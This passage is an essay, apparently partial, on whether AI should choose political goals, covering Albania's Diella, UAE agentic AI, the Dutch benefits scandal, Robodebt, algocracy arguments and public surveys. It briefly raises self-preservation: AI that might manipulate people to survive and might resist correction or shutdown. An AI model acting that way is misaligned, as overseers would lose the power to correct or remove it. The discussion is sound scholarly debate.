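In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement. He promised that public tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", as the Tirana Times (2025) reported. Rama and his government had therefore set the goal, without asking Diella whether honest procurement mattered more than quick or cheap procurement.

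The system's powers are much smaller than its title suggests. Diella began as a chatbot that helped citizens to use online government services. Enio Kaso, who helped to build it, said in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that it would help to draft the terms of procurement contracts, set the criteria for bidders and estimate the maximum price. He said that the human who accepted its suggestions would remain responsible. Rama has also said that he isn't delegating final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, a Romanian account of reporting by El País.

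Even these plans were still largely unrealized a year later. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) described monitoring purchases and evaluating tenders as work that Diella would eventually help with. An IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker. Most of what Diella has done is customer service, so it would be a mistake to cite Albania as a country that a machine helps to govern.

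Diella's legal position is unclear. The Tirana Times reported that the president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for the system. A year later, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that no named person was legally responsible for it, that its technical specifications had only just been drafted, and that its appointment faced a challenge in the Constitutional Court. The two accounts may be compatible, since Rama can owe parliament a political explanation for Diella even if no one has settled who would be liable to a company that lost a contract because of its advice.

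The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated fraud. In December 2025, prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, under house arrest. They suspect agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. AKSHI reports directly to Rama, according to Nicole Anliker of the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung.

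The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an international network of investigative journalists, reported in 2026 that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court had convicted the suspects by then, and the suspect tenders did not include the development of Diella. But the agency whose leaders are under investigation for procurement corruption is due to run the system meant to prevent it. The people who maintain an algorithm and supply its data may have cousins to favour, even if, as Rama likes to point out, technology has none.

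The affair supports the argument from accountability in one respect, because prosecutors could find people to investigate. It also shows that a minister's colleagues may protect her from the consequences. Digi24 reports that prosecutors accused Rama's deputy prime minister of breaching equality in public tenders, and that Rama resisted having parliament lift her immunity.

### The United Arab Emirates

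On 23 April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps towards an objective with little supervision. The official text, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, mentions "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote on X that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" (The National, *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, 2026).

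The first systems were more modest. At a government retreat in May, ministers launched four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent supports procurement teams and the customer service agent finds information for staff. The minister who leads the project, Mohammad Al Gergawi, says in Al Bayan's *محمد القرقاوي* that an agent is like an extra employee who does the tasks you set.

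The 50 per cent target is also ambiguous. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, an executive considers the target achievable if it covers services that AI only assists, but expects trust and accountability to limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

By September, AI had moved closer to the Cabinet's own work. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes a new "Cabinet AI Advisor" with 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, take account of national priorities and give ministers recommendations. The Cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with support from agentic AI, within what Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) calls "a governed framework".

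The priorities still come from people. A senior official summed up the policy as "Human leads, AI enables" in ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). But Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the deputy prime minister who oversees the project, wants agentic AI to help "shape policies and decisions" as well as deliver services, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). An AI system that selects which options ministers see can influence the goals they adopt, even if it has no vote.

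The UAE has no chain of accountability from voters to the government, so this case can't show what happens to a democratic one. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, and the partly elected Federal National Council has a mainly advisory role. Ministers are, however, accountable within the government in Bovens's sense. The April announcement makes them answer to the country's leaders for how quickly and how well they adopt AI. Under the framework in the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, teams under each minister set the targets and indicators for the change.

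In a 2026 opinion article, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They predict that errors will affect thousands of people before anyone notices, and that citizens will have to prove their innocence to a machine. The agents launched in May don't yet justify these forecasts. The writers' complaint about speed has firmer support, because a minister with a deadline for adopting AI has a reason to approve a system before anyone understands its faults.

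The strategy the Cabinet approved in November 2026 adds to this pressure. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports targets to cut the time for carrying out operations and developing strategies by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. Developing a strategy includes arguing about its purpose, and officials rewarded for halving the time may treat that argument as delay.

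### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents childcare support in advance and reclaims the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. Parliament and ministers set the goal of taking a harder line on fraud, with the support of most parties, after news reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch benefits.

From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined the riskiest ones by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as one of the model's indicators. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that officials received no explanation of why an application had a high score. They had to oversee the model without the independent information that helped the hotline staff in Pennsylvania.

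Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families in 2021. The injustice lasted for years, and 2021 was when the government fell. Their account also makes the algorithm too central. The model selected files for checking, but officials made the accusations, and investigators also targeted the clients of whole childcare agencies without needing the model. Much of the financial ruin came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which a parent who couldn't account for a small part of the costs might have to repay the benefit for the entire year. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

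A parliamentary committee investigated the affair and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. It found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament. Accountability failed because people at several levels had not asked questions or had accepted poor answers, not because of a machine.

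Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. His party then won the most seats in the March election, and in January 2022 he formed another government with the same coalition partners. Voters could have punished him and, on balance, chose not to. This is how the chain of accountability is supposed to work, though it was probably little comfort to the families.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. From 2015, the government divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If the average was higher and the person didn't supply evidence to explain the difference, the government could demand money back.

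Averaging annual income gives the right fortnightly figure for someone with steady pay, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The calculation spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while claiming benefits.

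Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, for example by contacting employers. The automated system removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh count 433,000 people and A$1.7 billion in supposed debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before it began, government lawyers had advised that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaging alone. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention that new legislation was needed. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejects that finding. The government had counted savings from debt recovery in its budget, so officials who questioned the method were also questioning money that ministers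 expected to have.

Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, which ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings to a higher court, where a defeat could have ended the scheme, and kept sending notices to other people. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that asked questions and passed judgement, but the consequences applied only to individual cases. The government dropped the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later repaid debts and settled a class action. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

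Robodebt was easy to understand and did not change through learning. Anyone could have worked through the example of the woman who lost her job. The case counts against the idea that a transparent algorithm guarantees accountability, and weakens the reply that a minister can answer for the system. Ministers were formally responsible throughout, but the people affected waited years for any of them to explain the scheme to a forum with the power to establish the facts.

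### Goals that changed without a debate

| Case | Who set the goal | What the government automated | Who has answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | The prime minister | Citizen services, with help on tenders planned | Rama politically; legal liability remains unclear |
| United Arab Emirates | The country's rulers and Cabinet | Support for staff and ministers, with more autonomy planned | Ministers, to the country's leaders |
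| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament and ministers | The selection of applications for checking | The government resigned |
| Robodebt | Ministers | The calculation of debts and much of the checking | A royal commission questioned ministers and officials after the scheme had ended |

In these cases, governments used algorithms, or planned to use them, to apply goals rather than to choose them. The cases can't show how a machine with a mandate to choose goals would behave, but they show that a goal can change while officials believe they are only applying it.

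Dutch politicians voted to stop benefit fraud, but they did not vote on how many innocent parents the state should pursue for each fraudster it caught. The choice of risk indicators and the all-or-nothing rule helped determine that ratio. Australia's parliament never decided that recovering money quickly mattered more than being right about who owed it, but the averaging formula and the expected savings led the government to put speed first. If a political goal includes how much weight one end gets against another, both governments had changed their goals.

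In Albania the same thing could happen through the criteria for bidders. If Diella recommended requiring companies to have ten years' experience, and officials accepted this without much thought, procurement would favour established firms over new ones. A minister might support or oppose that policy, but somebody should have to defend it in public.

Rather than rely on individual overseers, Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before a democratic body reviews and approves the system. Parliament could then question an indicator or a threshold before it harmed anyone. This wouldn't have made Dutch politicians care more about false accusations in 2013, when most of them wanted a crackdown, but it would have made it harder for them to say later that nobody had told them.

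The argument from accountability therefore leaves machines considerable room to suggest goals. A parliament could adopt a goal that an algorithm proposed, provided that its members debated it, could reject it and answered for it afterwards. The argument does rule out binding citizens to a goal that no one they can remove from office has adopted. Someone who thinks that an AI would judge the common good far better than any parliament may still find this loss of control acceptable, especially since some parliaments had the power to ask questions for years and didn't use it.

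## The argument for letting an AI decide what is good for all

Supporters of rule by AI can argue that better decisions are worth the loss of human control. Bad political decisions impoverish people and sometimes kill them, so a machine that reliably avoided such decisions would spare many people from harm. People harmed by human decisions could fairly ask why they should suffer so that humans can stay in charge.

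### The algocrat

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an autonomous system that governs by its own judgements about justice and the common good. It would read everything people have digitised, from Confucius and Darwin to patents, medical databases and restaurant menus. This record favours some groups over others, but Lechterman supposes that a truly intelligent system could correct for this because it would also have read the scholarship on bias.

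The algocrat would get citizens' preferences from their votes or their data, but it would not have to follow them. It would judge which preferences are relevant to a decision, which are worth considering and how to resolve conflicts between them fairly. Of the three bus plans, most residents might want plan A because it shortens their own journeys. The algocrat could still choose plan B if it judged that the city had neglected its poor districts for too long.

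Lechterman uses the algocrat to test why people value democracy. Instrumentalists think that only its results justify it. Compared with other systems, they say, democracies more reliably respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully, achieve prosperity, moderate inequality and give people what they want. An algocrat might do better on many or all of these counts. Current AI systems have biases, hackers can break into them, and more advanced ones might manipulate people to survive. But if engineers overcame these problems, Lechterman argues, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing power to an algocrat as "a moral obligation".

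Instrumentalists can resist rule by an algocrat for longer than this suggests, because results include rare disasters as well as ordinary years. Voters can replace a parliament that governs badly, but if an algocrat went wrong after people had lost the means to stop it, the damage could be permanent. Even a small chance of that might outweigh decades of better policy. Once the risk was low enough, however, instrumentalists would again be obliged to accept the algocrat's rule.

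### The decision box and the lottery

Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for giving AI power over policy from three premises:

- A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
- It should implement the policies that are best by that standard.
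- AI is better than humans at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and social and economic policy.

The last premise is hypothetical, and Sætra says readers can ignore the paper until the premise comes true. To test what would follow, he imagines a society that discovers a magical decision box. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies that do far better than those of human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use the box anyway, and then whether a human-made AI could play the same role.

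Sætra thinks an AI could decide what is good for all, under certain conditions. People must be able to supervise the system and step in when it fails, as many machine-learning models did when the pandemic changed the behaviour they had learned from. A democratic council could oversee the system and be accountable for it. Citizens must also take part in choosing society's direction. Sætra's model for this is WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped to design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The algorithm made the service more efficient, and people considered the outcome fairer.

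Sætra's proposal stops well short of an algocrat because citizens keep control of fundamental goals. But that control is hard to maintain, because fundamental values rarely come with weights. In one of his examples, a system sets traffic lights and speed limits to optimise the flow of traffic while minimising casualties. A city can't fully achieve both, since the safest speed limit would bring traffic close to a standstill. If citizens supply only the two values, the system has to decide how much delay to accept to prevent a death, and so it sets part of the goal. If citizens also supply the weights, they will have to do so for a great many policies, which brings back much of ordinary politics. In a later interview for Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that democracies always contain some technocracy but that people should be wary of going "all out".

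*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) starts from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures. In each, about 300 randomly chosen citizens would serve three-year terms and make the laws in one field, such as agriculture or tax, after hearing from experts. Guerrero expects these laws to work better and follow public opinion more closely, because wealthy interests would gain less from influencing these citizens than from influencing career politicians.

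Slater asks what follows if those two qualities are all that matter. He imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, which monitors the views of the whole population, gives everyone equal weight and can change policy at once. Landru would probably outperform the randomly chosen legislators on both counts, and at lower cost. Anyone who supported single-issue legislatures purely for their results should therefore prefer Landru. Guerrero doesn't claim that results are all that matter, and Slater rejects the idea. Slater intends the argument to show that a system could do very well on both measures and still lack something, which he thinks is the public's authorisation.

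### Better by whose standard?

Anyone who claims that an algocrat would govern better than a parliament needs a standard for judging which is better. The results on Lechterman's list can conflict, as when a policy increases both prosperity and inequality. A defender could reply that such conflicts don't matter if the algocrat beats parliament in every respect.

Residents should welcome a machine that kept the council from choosing the fourth bus plan, which did worse than plan A on every aim. But the machine would then have to choose among the remaining plans, and its skill at finding good plans does not justify putting its priorities above the residents'.

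Defenders of an algocrat have to show that it can also identify the right weights. People have no agreed way to check that, so they couldn't tell an algocrat with excellent moral judgement from one that was merely persuasive.

### Why knowing best might not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund argues that superior knowledge would not give anyone the right to rule, even if people could tell who had it. Debating the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), he called the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right gave people authority, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was true, and powerful Catholics would need to convince only themselves that it was true.

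In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. But he objects that power needs a justification acceptable to a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. He applies this test to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. A citizen can agree that education helps people to rule wisely and still suspect that the educated, as a group, have another failing, such as racism, that cancels out the benefit. A citizen could likewise admire an algocrat's reasoning and still suspect, perhaps wrongly but not crazily, that its training had left a flaw that no test had found.

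The philosopher Thomas Mulligan replies that objections of this kind would also defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. Jason Brennan answers Estlund by arguing that ignorant and irrational voters have no right to exercise power over others, without claiming that expertise entitles anyone to rule. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses his answer.

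Brennan's argument may count against some voters, but it doesn't show who should replace them. If a driver is too drunk to drive, the best driver on the street doesn't gain a right to his car. The analogy is limited, because the car can stay parked, while a society has to be governed by somebody or something. Estlund concedes in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too, and that the question of what makes someone boss can have a satisfactory answer. Estlund's argument therefore doesn't rule out an algocrat in every case, but its defenders would need to justify its rule by more than its intelligence.

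They would also have to say which algocrat people should obey. In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff argues that obeying an expert makes sense only if it makes up for something people can't do well themselves. In a society with many outlooks, people who have reason to obey an expert will often have reason to obey different ones. Suppose three companies each offered an algocrat with a different policy on inheritance tax. A citizen who had hoped to leave that question to a machine would need her own view on it to choose between them.

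### Equality under a ruler outside society

Another defence of democracy is based on equality. Giving some people more political power than others implies that those people are wiser or matter more. Citizens who regard one another as moral equals should therefore share power equally, even if a king would make better laws.

Lechterman doubts that this excludes an algocrat. It would not live among citizens or demand social privileges, and every human would be equally powerless in relation to it, so no one would be subordinate to a fellow citizen. Sætra similarly argues that if no human had made the magical decision box, no group would have particular grounds for objecting to its rule.

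Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a difficulty that doesn't depend on social rank. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when someone can interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if no one ever does. By this standard, citizens under a perfectly benevolent algorithmic ruler would still lack freedom unless they could effectively contest its decisions.

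A real algocrat would also have human makers. Sætra himself warns that putting an AI in power partly means giving power to the companies and individuals who built it, and that most of them want to maximise profit. An algocrat that answered to a company would restore inequality between people, so Lechterman's doubt is most convincing for a system that no human group controls. But if citizens can't control it either, Pettit's objection applies in full, because the system would dominate all of them equally.

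### The value of self-rule

Some philosophers now argue that democracy matters because it lets people see their society as their own work. As Lechterman describes this view, citizens of an algocracy could reasonably feel alienated from their laws even if the laws served their interests, because the laws would not come from their own agency.

Slater illustrates this with an assistant who orders office furniture without asking. The employer may feel wronged even if she would have chosen the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to make such decisions for her, she would have no complaint, but she might still feel that something was missing. Slater borrows the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, in which autonomous people decide what is valuable and live by that decision, through choices that make them responsible for the shape of their lives. Slater extends this account to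 whole societies, which he thinks must authorise important decisions if they are to govern themselves.

The argument is most doubtful when it is extended to societies. The employer is one person, while a nation includes people who voted against its laws. Someone who has lost every vote may feel no more like the author of those laws than she would under an algocrat. But she had a chance to persuade her fellow citizens and can try again, which gives her a connection to the outcome that Landru's subjects would lack, though it may be a weak one.

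Lechterman says it is unclear how much weight non-alienation should carry, since many people might give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice. A family ruined by the Dutch benefits system could sensibly prefer a just machine to a democratic parliament that ignored them for years. Self-rule probably matters more for some decisions than for others. Few people feel alienated because engineers time the traffic lights, but many would if a machine decided their country's abortion law.

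Self-rule can also have practical value. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that the available options may depend on who decides. If a village designs its own bus service, some residents may volunteer to drive the evening route, but they might refuse if a machine ordered them to do it. An imperfect choice from the village's wider set of options could therefore be better than the best choice from the machine's narrower set. A clever algocrat might foresee this and let the village decide, but it would then be giving back some of its power because self-rule produced better results.

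### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" more broadly than Lechterman. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the term covers any system in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how people take part in them, even if humans remain nominally in charge. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. He considers growing reliance on algorithms a threat to legitimacy because it makes both harder.

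Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. Workers once grouped similar goods together, so anyone could learn where to find a book. The company's software instead assigns each item to wherever there is space and plots a route for the worker collecting it. This is faster and less wasteful, and everyone understands its purpose, but no human could find their way around without the software. Danaher fears that public decision-making could gradually become like this.

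Danaher also argues that people need more than a general explanation of an algorithm. If it selects them for tax audits, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just be told that it finds likely tax evaders, though they don't need to understand every line of code. Yet he doesn't recommend dismantling such systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss and may sometimes be less biased than officials. He doubts that societies can keep all these benefits while people still understand the systems.

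Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity is not objectionable in itself, but undermines a government's legitimacy when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by these norms in the relevant sense. Even if this is true, the people who put an algorithm in charge still have obligations, including to explain the system to the public.

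Sætra suggests that people could judge an opaque system by its results, as politicians often do with economists' advice. This is reasonable when people have set the goal. If residents have asked for cleaner air, they can measure whether the air is cleaner without understanding how the system achieved it. But an algocrat would also decide which results to pursue. If bus journeys became longer while the air became cleaner, residents couldn't tell from the results whether the algocrat had managed the buses badly or had decided that clean air mattered more. They would need to know its reasons, so opacity is a much more serious problem when a system chooses goals than when it chooses only the means.

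Slater accepts AI-written laws if the public can vote on them and learn why the AI chose them over the alternatives. Only some people would need to understand the explanation, as long as they could explain it to the rest. Under that arrangement, though, Landru would draft the laws and the public would adopt them.

### Whether a people could vote to hand over power

In Slater's story, politicians follow Landru's advice for a long time. Then one of them departs from it, with bad consequences, and angry citizens vote in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. Landru's intelligence alone could not give it the authority to rule, but its supporters can now point to the vote as the source of that authority.

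However, the vote doesn't settle the matter for good. Citizens who were children at the time, or who had not yet been born, never agreed to it, and some who voted yes will change their minds. Mill held that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that makes their choices worth respecting. Slater makes a related point about societies. He argues that autonomy extends over a lifetime, so authorising the AI once is not enough and the public must keep having a say. He suggests "approval elections" every fifty years as one possibility but doesn't settle how often they should be held.

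Giving an AI the power to decide what is good for all is easier to defend if people can take that power back, in practice as well as in law. Parliaments already lend powers to central banks and regulators. A permanent transfer would bind later generations to a ruler they could neither choose nor remove, and no majority today has a convincing right to impose that on them.

Rost argues that ordinary delegation works because people can monitor the institution they delegate to, judge its performance and withdraw its powers. An AI vastly more capable than they are may understand them much better than they understand it. The usual safeguards could then fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. A legal power to shut the AI down also works only if the AI accepts being corrected or switched off, a property AI researchers call corrigibility. Rost says it is an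 open question whether engineers can guarantee this in a system capable of resisting.

Britain's departure from the European Union shows that a country can lose skills it needs even when its legal right to leave is clear. The EU had conducted Britain's trade negotiations for more than four decades, so after the 2016 referendum the government had very few experienced negotiators. It recruited a New Zealander, Crawford Falconer, as its chief trade negotiation adviser. Britain could draw on experience that other countries had kept, but if most countries had handed lawmaking to AI systems, there might be none to borrow.

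Holding approval elections only every fifty years would make this problem severe. A politician first elected at 30, just before the handover, would be about 80 at the first vote on whether to keep Landru. Few voters would remember any other government, and much of what they knew about Landru's performance might come from Landru. They could reasonably vote to keep a mediocre ruler because no replacement would be ready.

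The backup Sætra requires therefore has to include people who can govern, as well as an off switch. A society could leave some fields of law with a human parliament and occasionally take others back from the AI, so that legislators and officials kept their skills. If the AI were better at making law, this would mean accepting worse laws in those fields. An instrumentalist could tolerate them to keep the backup working, and someone who values self-rule would probably want this arrangement anyway.

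### What the public says

Surveys have found considerable support for giving AI political power, though the numbers depend heavily on the question asked. In 2019, IE University in Spain asked Europeans whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In Germany and the Netherlands, about 30 per cent did. Diego Rubio, who directed the university's Center for the Governance of Change, linked such attitudes to growing mistrust of politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

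The most often quoted figures come from the university's 2021 survey. Lechterman reports that 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. The question was about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI with access to the respondent's data. An AI with a few seats could still lose every vote, so these figures do not measure support for an algocrat.

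The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, an average of about 250 per country, so the national figures are rough. It also predates the widespread use of conversational language models, but *Could AI replace politicians?* (Interaksyon, 2026), by a philosopher at the same university, still cites its results as evidence of broad public support.

A survey by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project comes closer to testing whether people are instrumentalists, because respondents had to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Respondents were also reluctant to give AI smaller roles. Only 26.6 per cent would let it represent their arguments, and 13.5 per cent would base new policies or rules on common ground that an AI had identified.

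Many respondents, including at least 45 per cent of every demographic group measured, agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. This reason has nothing to do with competence, so a more capable AI would not remove the objection. It is much closer to the argument from self-rule. However, "accurately" is an odd word for choosing rules, and some people may have doubted that an AI could be accurate about them at all.

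König, using a representative German sample, distinguishes support for AI in public administration, AI that assists political decisions and AI that replaces political decision-making. These categories nearly separate means from goals, though an AI that replaced politicians would decide both. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people in Britain and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resist handing democratic decisions to machines. A poll question about "AI in politics" alone can't distinguish these attitudes.

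Support for AI rule may also depend on who would otherwise be in charge. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel designed *Ad Machina*, an experiment with about 2,500 Americans in summer 2024, to test whether people prefer their own party to an AI but favour an AI more when the other party holds power. If so, some support for AI rule reflects opposition to the current government and could vanish after the next election.

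*Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (King's College London, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human manager or an algorithmic one. Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to the workers' views on AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology could shift those views considerably. Opinions that new information can change this easily are a weak basis for permanently transferring power to an AI.

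### Votes for AI candidates

Few voters have chosen AI when it appeared on a ballot. *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI* (Lechterman, 2023) mentions trials of chatbot politicians in New Zealand, Russia, Denmark and Japan. Backers of the Russian chatbot Alisa promoted it as a rival to Vladimir Putin, but it never reached the ballot for the 2018 presidential election. Denmark's Synthetic Party, whose figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, did not collect enough signatures to stand in 2022.

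The best result came in the Japanese city of Tama in 2018, where Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor and promised to use AI in city government. He won 4,013 votes, about 9 per cent, and finished last of three candidates. In Britain's 2024 general election, AI Steve, the digital persona of the businessman Steve Endacott, received 179 votes in Brighton Pavilion, about 0.3 per cent. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He won 327 votes in the primary, about 3 per cent.

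The gap between 31 per cent of Britons in a survey and 0.3 per cent of voters in Brighton suggests that many people who like the general idea of AI politicians would not vote for the versions on offer. These results don't prove that the people who told pollsters they liked the idea were insincere. Independent candidates usually do badly, and these had little money and no record in office. Each was also a human who would have held the post and could have ignored the AI.

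In September 2025, a small Japanese party called Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would be its new leader. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had stepped down after the party won no seats in that year's elections to Tokyo's assembly and the upper house of parliament. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who was to act as the AI's assistant, said it would not direct members' political activities but would handle matters such as distributing resources among them. Like that of Albania's Diella, its title overstated its duties. The party had no common policy programme and let members form their own positions, so its leader had no political goals to set.

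## The argument for reading goals from citizens' data

A government could use an algorithm to find out what citizens want and then act on it, rather than let an algocrat overrule them whenever it calculated that they were mistaken. Elections give only a rough measure of what citizens want. A voter who wants faster buses, cleaner air and lower taxes gets one vote every few years, and may have to give it to a party that offers only two of the three. If an algorithm could work out each voter's view on each question, a government could follow public opinion much more closely without holding weekly votes.

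### Digital twins

In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to questions about his 2018 TED talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposes that each citizen could have a digital twin, a software model that predicts how that person would vote, or casts the vote for them. He compares it to the profile a music service uses to choose a listener's next song.

Hidalgo starts from the low participation in online direct democracy. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend about €30 million, but by his account only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website that put senate bills to the public for over a decade drew only a few thousand votes per bill. He concludes that people already have the means to vote on everything but lack the time and attention, which a twin could supply.

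A twin would learn from questionnaires and from its owner's corrections to its predictions. The owner could also let it use data she already generates, such as which newspapers she reads and what she buys. She would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wants people to keep their data in personal stores instead of on one company's platform, so that the algorithms run where the data is stored.

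Hidalgo wants to begin with unofficial trials. A university or newspaper might publish how the twins would have voted on a wealth tax, and readers could compare the result with parliament's vote. He says he doesn't want to replace existing democracies, although his talk was titled *A bold idea to replace politicians*. Lechterman describes the bolder version, in which twins negotiate to design and approve laws, and take over some or all of the politicians' work.

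### Data democracy

In his 2018 book *Future Politics*, the British barrister Jamie Susskind imagines a system he calls data democracy, which wouldn't need questionnaires. A central system would combine data on people's journeys, purchases, searches, social media activity and even metabolic rates into a detailed, constantly updated picture of what the public wants. This picture is meant to contain far more information than a vote, and politicians would use it when making laws. Lechterman points out that if politicians only process preferences, an AI could probably do that more reliably, so it could easily replace them.

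E-International Relations' review of *Future Politics* reports that Susskind himself worries such a system would undermine the way politics develops people's abilities, a benefit that John Stuart Mill emphasised. Citizens would no longer take part in politics because the system would use their data instead.

Innerarity calls this kind of politics a democracy of recommendations, because it infers what citizens want in the same way that platforms such as Amazon infer what their customers want. He thinks it is further off than the use of algorithms in administration, but he wouldn't be surprised if powerful people in the technology industry dreamed of imposing it.

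### From data to decision

Both proposals need the same five steps. In the case of the city's bus plans, they would work like this:

1. The system collects data about a resident, either her answers to questions or traces such as her journeys.
2. A model uses the data to estimate how much she cares about travel time, access and emissions.
3. From this estimate, the system predicts how she would rank plans A, B and C.
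4. An aggregation rule combines the predictions for all residents into one result.
5. The council considers the result, or the city carries it out automatically.

The proposals differ most in the first two steps. Hidalgo's twin belongs to one person, who can correct it, while Susskind's system builds a central picture of everybody. The city's goal is set only after these steps, when someone combines the predictions and makes the result binding. A wrong prediction then counts as a vote the citizen didn't intend.

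When Hidalgo wrote his answers, he thought the technology was far from ready. He had three "personal robots" at home and found the coffee machine more useful than either of the two that could talk. Language models have since made it possible to test the idea.

### Predicting Brazilians' choices

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) uses data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers on a website called Brazucracia were shown pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. The data covered 267 people, 67 policies and 8,719 choices.

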